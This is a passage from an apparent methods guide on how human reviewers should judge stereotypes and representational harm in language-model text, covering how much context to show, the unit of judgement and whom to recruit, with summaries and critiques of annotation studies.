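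This matters because a review team reads both flagged and unflagged passages. Flagged passages resemble the Twitter sample, since many of them look harmful, so seeing context will probably lead reviewers to change more judgments from harmful to harmless than the reverse. Unflagged passages resemble the Wikipedia sample. If reviewers see them without context, they will probably find too few harmful ones, and the team will overestimate the share of harmful passages that its flags catch.

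The tone of the preceding conversation also affects how reviewers label a tweet. In a sample of 250 tweets whose labels changed, Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the changes from toxic to harmless occurred after a neutral conversation. In one example, a tweet that uses foul language to cheer on mongooses that kill snakes follows a report that a python has swallowed a man. Changes from harmless to toxic were most common after negative conversations, often about politics. About 13 per cent of the toxic tweets in the sample were sarcastic.

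Not every changed label was an effect of context. For all 1,070 tweets, one of the researchers judged why the label had changed.

- In 55 per cent, readers needed the context.
- In 21 per cent, the label without context was simply wrong.
- In 10 per cent, the label with context was wrong, possibly because the conversation had misled people.
- In 14 per cent, the tweet was unclear either way and the choice was arbitrary.

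These are one person's opinions, but they suggest that nearly half of the changes came from ordinary disagreement or error. A team running this kind of comparison should have another panel repeat the task without context to find out how many labels change anyway.

All of these experiments measured toxicity, and context may affect judgments of representational harm differently. A friendly conversation can make a swear word harmless but may not do the same for a stereotype. The kind of context reviewers need may also differ. To judge whether the passage about Ana reduces her to her disability, they may need the rest of the story to see whether she does anything except overcome obstacles.

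### Context for text that a model wrote

Newer studies have tested how context affects ratings of language model output, but mostly ratings of safety rather than of harm to groups. *Safe for Whom?* examined advice about money and health from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators who knew the user's circumstances rated the same replies as significantly less safe than evaluators who knew nothing about the user. A reply that suits most people may be dangerous for someone in debt, and reviewers can't tell this from the wording alone.

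*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) is a related experiment on users' requests rather than models' answers. It placed harmful-looking requests in different contexts and found that context had a large, statistically significant effect on whether people considered them safe. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the dataset has 450 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 crowdworkers judged each combination.

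Reviewers of a model's output usually need the prompt as well, because without it they can't tell whether a stereotype was unprompted or reflected the setting and style of the request. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) gave six models a choice between stereotyped and other sentences while changing the stated year, the audience or the style of the request. Presenting the prompt as overheard gossip raised the rate of stereotyped choices in five models, by 3 to 7 percentage points. When the implied audience seemed unlike the group in question, the rate rose by about 13 points for DeepSeek and 12 for Grok. Four of the six models chose stereotypes more often when the prompt was set in 1990 than when it was set in 2030.

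More context can also bias a judgement. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used GPT-5-mini to rate how models replied to simulated users in crisis. The researchers gave it a description of the user's situation but withheld the earlier conversation, so that a model's previous replies would not influence the rating of the current one. This is sensible when each reply has to stand alone, but it can miss harm that builds up over several replies, as when a chatbot keeps steering a conversation about work back to the user's disability.

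Evidence is mixed on whether context improves LLM judges, language models that rate text in place of people. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that extra information about a request consistently helped the judges on one set of prompts but made no significant difference on another. Irrelevant information had little effect on most judges. People may be easier to distract, given how the Wikipedia crowdworkers responded to long threads.

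Reviewers would have less to read if they were given extra context only where it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict from a post alone whether seeing the parent post would change people's judgement. Of the 250 posts it ranked most sensitive to context, 99 were in fact sensitive, compared with 43 of 250 random posts. The same approach might work for stereotypes, but someone would first have to label a large collection of stereotyped passages with and without context.

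### What an isolated sentence leaves open

Govil, Jain and colleagues (2024) argue in *COBIAS* that many of the sentences researchers use to test models for stereotypes lack the context needed to interpret them. Their example is the claim that men are better than women at physical labour. An employer who applies it to job candidates is biased, but it could be a neutral observation in a discussion of biological differences. They set out to measure how much a sentence depends on that missing context.

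The study began with 3,614 sentences from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. GPT-3.5 marked places in each sentence where a detail could be added, such as which women or which office the speaker meant. Three people then judged whether these places were suitable, and they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance (a kappa of −0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Interviews showed that they had different ideas of what context was. Two more people, who shared a background in computing, reached a kappa of 0.71. Asking reviewers whether a passage "needs more context" is therefore unlikely to work unless the team explains what it means by context.

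Govil and colleagues kept 2,291 sentences, and GPT-3.5 wrote 35 fuller versions of each. Three language models then scored every version by how hard its words are to predict from one another. Let τ(x) be this score for the original sentence x, and τ(xᵢ) the score for its i-th fuller version. The variance caused by the added details is:

V(x) = 100 × [ (1/n) Σ (τ(xᵢ) − τ(x))² ] / τ(x)

Here n is 35. The final score, which lies between 0 and 1, is:

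COBIAS(x) = ln(1 + V) / (1 + ln(1 + V))

If V is small, the details hardly affect how predictable the words are, which Govil and colleagues take to mean that the sentence already had enough context. They say that a higher COBIAS score indicates a more reliable sentence, but the printed formula does the reverse, giving 0 when the details make no difference and approaching 1 as the variance grows.

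The scores did correlate at 0.65 with human ratings of whether 500 of the sentences had enough context. High scores therefore seem to go with sentences that have more context, but either the formula contains a misprint or the theory behind it is wrong. The human ratings are also not very reliable, because the researchers made them themselves and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.18. Of the five test collections they scored, RedditBias, which consists of text from Reddit, scored highest at 0.76 and CrowS-Pairs lowest at 0.57.

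Even a corrected formula would measure how predictable words are, which is only loosely related to what a sentence means. Adding the name of an obscure town could change the score a great deal without changing the stereotype. The basic complaint about sentences without surrounding text is still fair, and it applies to anyone who asks reviewers to judge one.

### Words, passages, pairs and patterns

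Surrounding text cannot reveal every harm, because some harms lie in a pattern across many passages. Suppose a model calls the main character "inspiring" in 300 of 1,000 stories about disabled people and in 20 of 1,000 stories about other people. A reviewer who reads one of the 300 stories, even in full, sees a compliment. Reviewers need to compare the two sets of stories to see that the model largely reserves the compliment for one group.

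The smallest unit, a word or short phrase, is quick to judge and easy to count. *Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for working with small units. Its software has an LLM pick out the fragments of a text that matter for a chosen criterion, describe what each one does, and rate it. In one example, a model explains the immune system to a child, and the software picks out cells "shooting their special microscopic guns" and cells that move like tanks. It groups these fragments as war imagery although they share no words. Someone looking for stereotypes could use such groups to find the same patronising idea in many different wordings.

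Using the software, ten people who build or study AI systems found 48 per cent more cases where the LLM's ratings were inconsistent or differed from their own judgement than they did using scores for whole texts. The study was small, and participants were checking an LLM's ratings, not identifying harm. Even so, people may find it easier to dispute a rating of one phrase than a score for a whole story.

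However, splitting a text into fragments hides the connections between them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a reader may need to see how a horror story builds tension from one part to the next. Their software also scores a text by the share of its fragments that are acceptable, weighting each equally, so a story with nine acceptable fragments and one containing a slur would score 90 per cent.

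Reviewers who see a whole passage can tell from context whether "helpless" describes a character or quotes a bully. They also judge something that people might actually read. But they can't tell from a passage alone whether the model would have written the same thing about someone else.

Reviewers can answer that question with matched pairs, such as the female "nurse" and the male "doctor", where only the group in the prompt changes. But one pair is weak evidence, because a model may write different stories for the same prompt. Reviewers need to see several pairs, ideally including some where the group stays the same, to judge how much the stories vary anyway.

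Pairs also encourage reviewers to assume that equal wording means equal harm. In one pair from CrowS-Pairs, the first sentence says everyone knows Jews can't be trusted, and the second says the same of Christians. Govil and colleagues object that neither sentence explains who "everyone" is or what these people can't be trusted with. The sentence about Jews also repeats an old antisemitic accusation, which has no counterpart for Christians in Europe or North America. A model that produced both sentences equally often would pass the test while repeating the accusation.

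General patterns are the most abstract unit. They can show that a model uses a word, a job or a kind of ending only for one group, and they reduce thousands of texts to a list short enough for people to review in full. But reviewers no longer see how the model expressed the pattern. A story about a Jewish banker might portray him as greedy, describe the prejudice he faces, or mention his job only in passing, and all three would count equally toward the same pattern.

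### Judging 1,580 patterns without the stories

The StereoTales study by Le Jeune and colleagues is a large test of reviewing at this level. It reduced about 650,000 stories, each about 200 words long, to 1,580 pairings of traits. Its prompts combined 79 traits, such as "low income", with 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to hospital, and native speakers translated them into all ten languages.

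Three LLMs then recorded the main character's other traits from a fixed list, entering "unknown" when they disagreed or found no evidence. The researchers checked this step on 30 stories in English and French. The LLMs' labels matched the researchers' own 86.5 per cent of the time and contradicted them 4.8 per cent.

The 247 British participants each rated 50 pairings without seeing the stories. In an example from the instructions, characters with a basic education are conservative more often than characters with other levels of education. The instructions defined a harmful stereotype as a widely held belief that could contribute to prejudice, discrimination or unfair treatment. Participants were asked for their own opinions, not what they thought society would say.

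An appendix describes the five-point scale differently, as running from "Not acceptable" to "Fully acceptable", which would reverse the meaning of every rating. But participants were asked about harmful stereotypes in the instructions they saw, and the results make sense only if the ratings are read that way.

A pairing counts as harmful if its median rating is at least 4, so at least four of the seven raters must agree or strongly agree. The median does not reflect how strongly the others object. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 and 4 make a pairing harmful despite a mean of 2.7, while 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5 make it benign despite a mean of 3.9. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairings. When the same 23 models rated the pairings, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human panel's.

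The statements omit the size of the difference as well as the stories. "More often" could mean that a trait's frequency rises from 1 to 3 per cent or from 30 to 90 per cent, and participants who would object to the second increase might not mind the first. Adding the two percentages and a few random excerpts to each statement would lengthen the task but give participants a fuller picture of what the models wrote.

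The choice of panel is harder to defend. The British panel was 89.9 per cent White, and it judged patterns from stories in Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and seven other languages. Each pairing received one verdict, whichever language it came from. Yet the study's results suggest that location matters. About half of the occurrences of harmful pairings were confined to one or two languages for the model concerned. The link between "rural" and "illiterate", for example, appeared almost only in languages that the researchers associate with developing countries.

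Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately chose participants from a single country. They argue that people from different cultures would give opposing ratings to the same stereotype, which would dilute the results, and that a uniform panel provides a consistent reference point. They accept that British participants may miss stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere, so they describe their counts of harmful pairings as lower bounds.

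This defence is only partly convincing. A single panel is useful for comparing models because it applies the same standard to all of them. It is less useful for deciding whether a pattern in Hindi stories harms people in India. Disagreement between British and Indian reviewers would itself be informative. The counts are also lower bounds only if outsiders always err by missing harm, and British participants might equally see a slur in a pairing that people elsewhere consider ordinary.

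Because the list of patterns is short, fixing this problem takes fairly little reviewer time. Participants took a median of 15.6 minutes for 50 pairings, so the whole panel worked for about 64 hours. Ten national panels of the same size would need about 640 hours, while reading all the stories once, at 240 words a minute, would take around 9,000 hours. Le Jeune and colleagues have released the pairings and their rating software so that others can repeat the study with different panels.

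### Abstraction inside a sentence

How abstract a sentence is affects how strongly it suggests a stereotype. "She kicks him" describes one act, while "she is aggressive" generalizes from that kind of act to a lasting trait. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) uses this difference as one of several signs of stereotyping. The signs come from a 2019 review by Camiel Beukeboom and Christian Burgers of how people pass on stereotypes through language.

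| Feature | Stronger sign of a stereotype | Weaker sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who the sentence is about | A whole group ("women") | One person ("the girl") |
| How it names the group | A noun ("Asians") | An adjective ("he is black") |
| What it reports | A trait ("she is aggressive") | An act ("she kicks him") |
| Whether it gives a reason | No explanation | An explanation of the behaviour |

The first and third features are connected. One person's act is little evidence about anyone else. Describing the act as a trait suggests that the person will do it again, and attributing the trait to a group suggests that its other members will too. A writer can do both without using hostile words.

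Detailed explanations can signal bias because people tend to explain what they did not expect. A story might describe at length how a blind woman managed to finish a report, but not how her sighted colleagues finished theirs. Even if every sentence described a single act, the story would still present her competence as surprising. Reviewers would be more likely to notice this in a matched pair than in a passage.

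To test the scheme, two people classified 100 sentences from CrowS-Pairs about race or gender. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.96 overall and lowest, at 0.93, on whether a sentence was abstract or concrete. This is far higher than the agreement on context in COBIAS, probably because people can identify a verb or an adjective without deciding whether anything is harmful.

Görge and colleagues then compared these features with an existing human ranking of how strong each stereotype was. Whether the sentence referred to a whole group or an individual had the most influence, followed by the connotation of the group's name and how abstract the sentence's content was. A score built from the features differed from the human ranking by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, which left little room for large errors. All 100 sentences were stereotypes,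 so the test can't show that the features separate stereotypes from ordinary sentences.

Two sentences about individuals both scored 0.51 on the linguistic features, but their human ratings differed. People gave 0.32 to one in which a player called Jamal makes an athletic play that gives his team the lead, and 0.63 to one in which a mother says no "because Jeremy is black". Grammar can draw a reviewer's attention to a generalisation, but the harm in the second sentence comes from what the mother decides and why, which the features miss.

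The same research raises a doubt about asking reviewers to rate general patterns. If people see a stronger stereotype when a sentence refers to a whole group, then summarising many stories as "when religion is Jewish, the profession is finance" may itself affect the rating, even if none of the stories makes such a generalisation. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but a team could do so by having one panel rate the summary and another rate a sample of the stories.

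### Matching the question to what reviewers see

The unit and context that reviewers see should depend on what the team wants to know. A team with several questions should give reviewers a separate task for each and show them general patterns last. Once reviewers know that a model calls disabled people inspiring 15 times as often as other people, they can no longer judge a single passage as an ordinary reader would.

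| Question | What reviewers judge | Context to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Does this passage insult or mock a group? | The passage | The text just before it, and who is speaking |
| Does the story reduce a character to one trait? | The whole story, with the passage marked | The prompt |
| Does the wording turn an act into a lasting trait? | A single sentence | Enough to identify the person or group it describes |
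| Does the system answer differently when only the group changes? | Several matched pairs | Both prompts |
| Does the system reserve a word or role for one group? | A general pattern | How often it occurs for each group, with a random sample of passages |
| Does a pattern reinforce a harmful stereotype? | A general pattern | The language and country concerned, with sample stories |
| Does the system leave a group out? | A set of answers to the same prompt | The prompt and the number of answers |

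## Choosing the reviewers: specialists, affected communities and the public

After deciding what to show reviewers, a team has to choose the reviewers. The passage about Ana could go to a scholar who studies portrayals of disability, to disabled people, or to crowdworkers. Each group knows different things about the passage, so a team that consults only one will get an incomplete answer.

The main argument for using specialists, who have professional or scholarly knowledge of the subject or the group, is that they know the relevant history. They can recognize meanings that a general reader has no reason to know, such as the old accusations behind phrases that link Jewish people to finance. They can also tell whether a pattern is new or repeats one that scholars documented decades ago.

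Community reviewers belong to the group that a passage portrays. They know how the portrayal affects people in that group, often because someone has treated them according to it. Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *I wouldn't say offensive but*, asked disabled people to discuss a chatbot's stories about disability. In some of the stories, friends lifted or pushed wheelchair users who had not asked for help. One participant who uses a wheelchair recalled people in grocery stores pushing him out of their way. A non-disabled reader could easily see the friends in the stories as kind.

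The public matters because much representational harm comes from how a text affects ordinary readers. A story can hurt disabled people by changing what other people expect of them, so a team needs to know what those people take from it. Asking them whether a passage is harmful may not reveal this, since people can absorb a stereotype without noticing it. Asking what they think a character such as Ana is like is probably more useful.

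### Specialists and lay readers

In *Capturing Contentiousness*, Brate, Nesterov and colleagues (2021) gave specialists and lay people the same task to build a Dutch collection called ConConCor (Contentious Terms in Context Corpus). They used 2,715 excerpts from Dutch newspapers printed between 1890 and 1941. Each contained a word that might be offensive or otherwise sensitive today, or a suggested alternative to one. Most of the words came from a guide by the Dutch National Museum of World Cultures, so specialists had shaped the task before anyone judged an excerpt.

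Reviewers read five-sentence excerpts and judged whether a given word was contentious in that context. Humanities scholars made 1,000 judgements on 150 excerpts, and 416 crowdworkers made 20,800 judgements on 2,570 excerpts.

The specialists agreed with each other more than lay people did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.46, 0.50 and 0.65 for the specialists' three batches of excerpts, while the median for lay people was 0.39. In a later talk, *Culturally Aware AI*, Nesterov (2022) gave the specialists' median as 0.53, but the median of the three published values is 0.50.

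This comparison is weaker than it looks because, judging by the totals, only five excerpts went to both groups. Brate and colleagues also removed historical place names such as "Bombay", which had divided the specialists, before the lay people's review. That probably made the lay people's task easier.

The five shared excerpts are more informative. Brate and colleagues chose them because the specialists had been unanimous about them, then showed them to all 416 lay people. On three excerpts, 93 to 95 per cent of the lay people agreed with the specialists. On the other two, only 40 and 56 per cent did.

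High agreement doesn't prove that the specialists were right, since people with similar training may share blind spots. A team can also raise agreement by excluding some reviewers. When Brate and colleagues dropped the 83 people who agreed least with the others, median agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50. They suggest that careful selection can bring lay results up to the specialists' level, but removing the people who disagree most will raise agreement in almost any group.

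The study also found that 220 people judged at least one word contentious in one excerpt and acceptable in another. All seven reviewers of one excerpt objected to "barbarians" where it described non-Chinese people as uncivilised. All eight reviewers of another accepted it where a socialist promised to take revenge with propaganda rather than "the barbarians' weapons". So lay people were taking context into account.

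Specialists don't necessarily find more harm than amateurs. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, had feminist and anti-racist activists label 6,909 tweets, then gave the same tweets to amateurs from a crowdsourcing site. The activists labelled about 15 per cent of the tweets racist, sexist or both. The amateurs, by majority vote, labelled about 26 per cent that way, and they labelled tweets racist but not sexist about four times as often as the activists did (5.8 per cent against 1.4).

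The activists used written tests for hate speech and could skip tweets when they were unsure, so their method may explain some of the difference. Waseem also treated them as a single reviewer to protect their privacy, so nobody can tell how much they disagreed.

The amateurs' majority verdicts matched the activists' labels poorly (kappa = 0.34), but their unanimous verdicts matched better (kappa = 0.70). Waseem therefore proposes that specialists should mainly judge the cases that divide amateurs. This would save a lot of specialist time, but flattering stereotypes could be missed. A lay panel might agree unanimously that Ana's story is uplifting, and then no specialist would see it.

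### What members of a group notice

Gadiraju and colleagues held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults, usually three at a time. A moderator gave a chatbot prompts such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities completing a task", and the participants discussed the answers and asked the chatbot follow-up questions. In one story, a man in a wheelchair couldn't cross the street because there was no ramp, until a little girl carried him across.

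Participants objected that disabled characters repeatedly depended on strangers, wanted to be cured, or won praise for ordinary tasks, but they rarely called the stories offensive or toxic. They described many of the stories as "inspiration porn", the same criticism that Desimone and Alonso Alemany make of the passage about Ana. They also noticed that the stories focused on wheelchairs and missing limbs and neglected invisible disabilities, and one participant concluded that "the bot has a non-disabled mind".

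The study shows what disabled people can see in such text, but all its participants were disabled, so it can't show that other readers would have missed these patterns. The moderator also asked whether the chatbot was making assumptions about disability, which may have prompted some of the criticism.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared how three pools of young adults in the United States rated the same 25,500 news comments. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the researchers sampled the rest without regard to identity. Five people from each pool rated each comment, giving 382,500 sets of ratings.

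The table shows the control pool's odds of applying each label, divided by the other pool's odds. A figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control compared with African American pool | Control compared with LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
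| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

Most of these differences are statistically significant but small. If the LGBTQ pool called a comment toxic 50 per cent of the time, an odds ratio of 0.957 means the control pool would do so 49 per cent of the time. The African American pool was slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment insulting.

Averages across comments can hide larger differences on individual ones. For about 12 per cent of comments, each identity pool's average toxicity rating was at least one point away from the control pool's on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Two panels of five people from the same background would sometimes differ by that much too, but Goyal and colleagues had no second control pool to show how often.

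The design may also have reduced the differences. Candidates had to answer at least 75 per cent of 50 screening questions correctly, and the recruiting company chose the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues sensibly left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of this test, but people whose idea of toxicity differed from the researchers' were still less likely to be selected.

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups. Six people rated each post, and three of them belonged to the group it was about. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts.

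That figure means little by itself, because two panels of three people often differ by chance. If everyone had a one in four chance of calling a post toxic, whatever their background, the two panels' majority verdicts would differ on 26 per cent of posts. The direction of the differences is more informative. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

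Suvarna and colleagues asked both members of a group and outsiders whether a post would be toxic to that group. The outsiders had to guess how members would feel, and they guessed too high for some groups and too low for others. It seems that members are better placed to say which passages their group would mind, though they don't always notice more harm than outsiders do.

### Noticing more and being entitled to decide

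There are two arguments for community review. The epistemic argument is that members of a group know more about how text harms it, so their verdicts are more accurate. The political argument is that people should have a say in how others portray them, especially if they have had little say before. Goyal and colleagues combine the two when they suggest that people who are likely to be targets are "best equipped to label the data" and should determine what counts as toxic.

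The epistemic and political arguments lead to different conclusions when outsiders object to a passage that the group accepts. Under the epistemic argument, the outsiders could still be right, because members may have grown used to bad treatment. Some of Gadiraju and colleagues' participants were inclined to excuse a chatbot because they expected little from it. Under the political argument, the group's verdict stands even if outsiders would have judged as accurately.

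Comparing verdicts can test only the epistemic argument, and the results so far are too mixed to justify giving community reviewers the final say on grounds of accuracy alone. The political argument is a better reason to do so, but acting on it requires more from a team. A company that pays disabled people to rate passages, but sets the threshold for harm itself and remains free to ignore the result, has only consulted them. The reviewers also have no mandate from other disabled people. A team that takes the political argument seriously would need to give community organisations some power, such as the right to approve the definition of harm or to block text that fails the review.

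Even then, a group's authority over its own portrayal doesn't extend to every factual question. Disabled people are entitled to reject the story about Ana, but a team would have to study employers to find out whether the story leads them to expect exceptional determination from disabled staff. A group's authority also doesn't settle a dispute over a passage that portrays two groups whose members disagree.

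### How well identity predicts a verdict

A practical objection to recruiting reviewers by identity is that a person's background is a weak predictor of how they will judge a passage. Assuming otherwise is an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual is like from a group's average.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing a person's demographic group helps predict how they label toxicity, using 111,780 labels from 5,002 people in the United States. They trained a model to predict each person's labels, then added a component for the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they also trained versions that assigned people to these groups at random. Using people's real groups did not significantly improve predictions over either the original model or the random groups. For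 women, for example, the scores were 62.2 without group information, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with random groups.

This is good evidence that identity adds little once a model has seen how a person judges other comments. The model had learned from each person's own labels, about 22 per person on average, but a team choosing new reviewers has no such record. The comments could also be about any topic, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group membership to matter more when the text is about the reviewer's own group.

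*PluriHarms* (2026) measured how well 13 reviewer traits, including age, gender, ethnicity, politics, religiosity and experience of online toxicity, explained the variation in harm ratings. Ten of the traits were significant predictors, but together they explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation. Allowing traits to interact raised the figure to 6.9 per cent. Most of the variation came from differences between the prompts rated.

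A reviewer's identity is a poor guide to how that person will rate a passage, but the make-up of a panel can still change its verdict. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.31 standard deviations in their average ratings, so that group membership explains 2.3 per cent of the variation. If ratings follow a bell curve and half of the first group would call a borderline passage harmful, about 62 per cent of the second group would do so. A majority of a nine-person panel would then call the passage harmful 50 per cent of the time if all its members came from the first group, and 77 per cent of the time if they all came from the second.

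Reviewers' beliefs seem to matter more than their identity, at least when they judge racism. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States about their beliefs and politics and had them rate 15 posts, five of which were prejudiced against Black people. The table shows how their answers correlated with how racist they found those five posts. A negative correlation means that people who scored higher on a measure tended to find the posts less racist.

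| Characteristic of the participant | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |

Black and White participants didn't differ significantly in how racist they found the posts, but Black participants found them somewhat more offensive, by 0.30 standard deviations. Only 13 per cent of participants were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

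The correlation with racist beliefs arises partly because the scale and the posts overlap. The scale measured whether people deny racial inequality, and one of the five posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who holds that view is unlikely to call the post racist. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, also found that people with more racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. Sap and colleagues again reported no significant effect of race on those ratings.

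*Who and What?* (2026) also found that attitudes predicted toxicity ratings better than demographic traits did. The only two characteristics that predicted ratings in all three of its tests were whether people were fine with seeing a post and whether they thought a site should remove it. Both are close to a judgment of whether the post is toxic, and a team can learn them only after someone has read the post, so they are of little use for recruiting reviewers.

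Sap and colleagues' results are most relevant to a public panel. Their 641 participants were 59 per cent liberal and 29 per cent conservative, and a panel with the opposite balance would probably have found the same posts less racist. A team that reports how the public reads a passage should therefore record its reviewers' politics and relevant beliefs. It shouldn't exclude people for holding prejudiced views, because they are part of the public. A team deciding whether a post is racist, however, has good reason to give those people's answers less weight.

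### Disagreement within a community

Members of a group disagree with each other. Gadiraju and colleagues note that some people prefer "disabled people" and others "people with disabilities", so either term could annoy part of the community. Their participants also disagreed about how much to expect of a chatbot. One thought it unfair to be critical because "it's AI", while another thought a system trained on so much material should do better than a person.

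Some reviewers judge text by how they think it would affect other people. Many of Gadiraju and colleagues' participants weren't offended themselves but thought that more sensitive people might be. Participants in *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of generated images, also rated harm to themselves lower than harm to others, although the gap was smaller for women and for people who weren't White. When one disabled reviewer tells a team that a text is harmful, the reviewer may be describing a personal reaction or guessing at somebody else's.

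Suppose one in five disabled readers would object to the passage about Ana. A single disabled reviewer would probably approve it, and there is a 51 per cent chance that nobody on a panel of three would object. A team would need 14 disabled reviewers to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one who objects. If a team has only three and none of them objects, it can report that result, but it can't claim that disabled people in general have no objection.

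Reviewers who share one identity also differ in others. A disabled woman may see something in Ana's story that neither a disabled man nor a non-disabled woman would. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made this point about discrimination in 1989, arguing that racism and sexism together have effects that neither explains alone. Waseem followed her by giving reviewers a separate label for tweets that were both racist and sexist.

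Studies that divide people into separate pools tend to lose combinations of identities. Goyal and colleagues put each person in only one pool and asked that no more than 6.75 per cent of the African American pool also be LGBTQ. This made the comparison cleaner, but it left few people who could judge a comment about Black gay men from experience. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), which compares how disabled people and AI systems identify ableism, calls for involving disabled people with intersecting identities.

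No review team can cover every combination of characteristics. Four characteristics with three categories each produce 81 combinations, and five reviewers for each would require 405 people. Starting with the combinations that appear in the flagged text is more practical.

Broad labels such as nationality cause a similar problem. Participants in India tested image generators for *Going PLACES* (2026). A request for "a religious Indian" produced only Hindu imagery, and a participant from Karnataka, in the south, noticed that a request for a bride at an Indian wedding produced only North Indian ceremonies. A panel of Hindu reviewers from Delhi would meet a requirement for Indian reviewers but might miss both omissions.

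The difficulty is greatest when a study covers the whole world. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, examined 500,000 stories set in the United States and written by five LLMs. They focused mainly on the Global Majority, which they define as the 135 countries in a United Nations group of developing nations. In stories with two characters of unequal status, characters with a non-American nationality had the lower position 8,919 times and the higher position 145 times. They were usually the patient or the struggling student, and hardly ever the doctor or the star pupil.

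The researchers used software for the counting but had to judge for themselves how the stories portrayed people. They read a random subset, grouped similar phrases into themes and discussed disputed cases until they all agreed. In one story, a shy Indian recruit called Raj has "brilliant but unpolished talent" and finds an "American father" in his mentor. In another, an American cardiologist saves a girl in a "makeshift clinic" in rural Guatemala.

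All four authors are immigrants or arrivants from the Global Majority, or their descendants, and they disclose this along with their ties to American institutions. They probably saw things that a team without that experience would have missed. But four people can't represent 135 countries, and they report only their final consensus, so readers can't tell how often they disagreed at first. No reviewers from outside the team checked the themes. A doctor in Guatemala might object to the clinic story for different reasons than a Guatemalan asylum seeker in Texas would, or might find it realistic. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues write that the communities most directly affected, such as asylum seekers, are best equipped to criticise this kind of research.

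### Recruiting a panel

Recruitment should start with the text. Before advertising for reviewers, a team can read a sample of the passages and note who they portray, who is likely to read them and what subjects they deal with. For Ana's story, the notes might look like this.

| Question | Answer for Ana's story | Reviewers to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it portray? | A disabled woman | Disabled women, including some with the disability named in the prompt, and other disabled people |
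| Who will read it? | Spanish-speaking users of the system, most of them not disabled | Spanish speakers of different ages and political views |
| What does a reviewer need to know? | How stories have portrayed disability, and how support at work and in education operates | Scholars of disability and media, and people who arrange support for disabled students or staff |

The team should then compare this list with the people it already has. If a company's staff includes software engineers and a lawyer but no disabled women, the team should look for disabled women first. Some people fill two places, such as a blind scholar of disability who is both a specialist and a community reviewer. She is still one person, and when she objects to a text, the team should ask which kind of knowledge her objection rests on.

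Large crowdsourcing sites make it easy to recruit reviewers from some groups and hard to recruit them from others. Suvarna and colleagues chose their eight groups from a list of 13, partly because those eight were well represented on the site they used. The eight did not include disabled people. A team that relies on the same site will tend to review harm to the groups it can find there. To cover other groups, it may have to approach community organisations or a specialist recruiter. Gadiraju and colleagues used an outside recruiter and arranged sign language interpreters where participants needed them, but still found only two deaf participants and one who was non-verbal, compared with 20 who were blind.

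Screening questions should let people choose more than one identity and describe themselves in their own words, as Gadiraju and colleagues' survey did. A team also needs to tell candidates why it is asking. Goyal and colleagues had the recruiting company keep the personal details, so the researchers saw ratings only under pseudonyms. A team can record beliefs with a handful of questions, one for each attitude, as Sap and colleagues did in their second study.

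In the same study, each post went to two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black participants, so no post depended on a single kind of reader. A team reviewing passages about disability might likewise send each one to several community reviewers with different disabilities. When Gadiraju and colleagues' recruiter grouped people with the same kind of disability, participants could talk easily about shared experiences but had less chance to hear how other disabled people's needs differed from theirs.

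A competence test can reasonably check that people can read the language and follow the instructions, but a test with contested answers removes the disagreement that the team is recruiting people to find. ConConCor's specialists were unanimous on five excerpts, two of which divided the lay people. When Brate and colleagues removed the 30 people who had given three or more "wrong" answers on those five excerpts, median agreement rose only from 0.39 to 0.41.

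Gaps in a review panel are hard to fix later. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three ways of correcting hate speech classifiers trained on majority labels, and none recovered accuracy on the posts that people had disagreed about. If a team can't find any deaf reviewers, it should say so next to its verdicts on deaf characters and treat those verdicts as provisional.

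## Writing the definition, the questions and the scale

After choosing its reviewers, a team has to give them a rubric of written definitions, questions and answer options that tells them what to look for and how to answer. Some disagreement that seems to come from the reviewers actually comes from the rubric, and rewriting a question is easier than recruiting a new panel.

### A shared definition or each reviewer's own view

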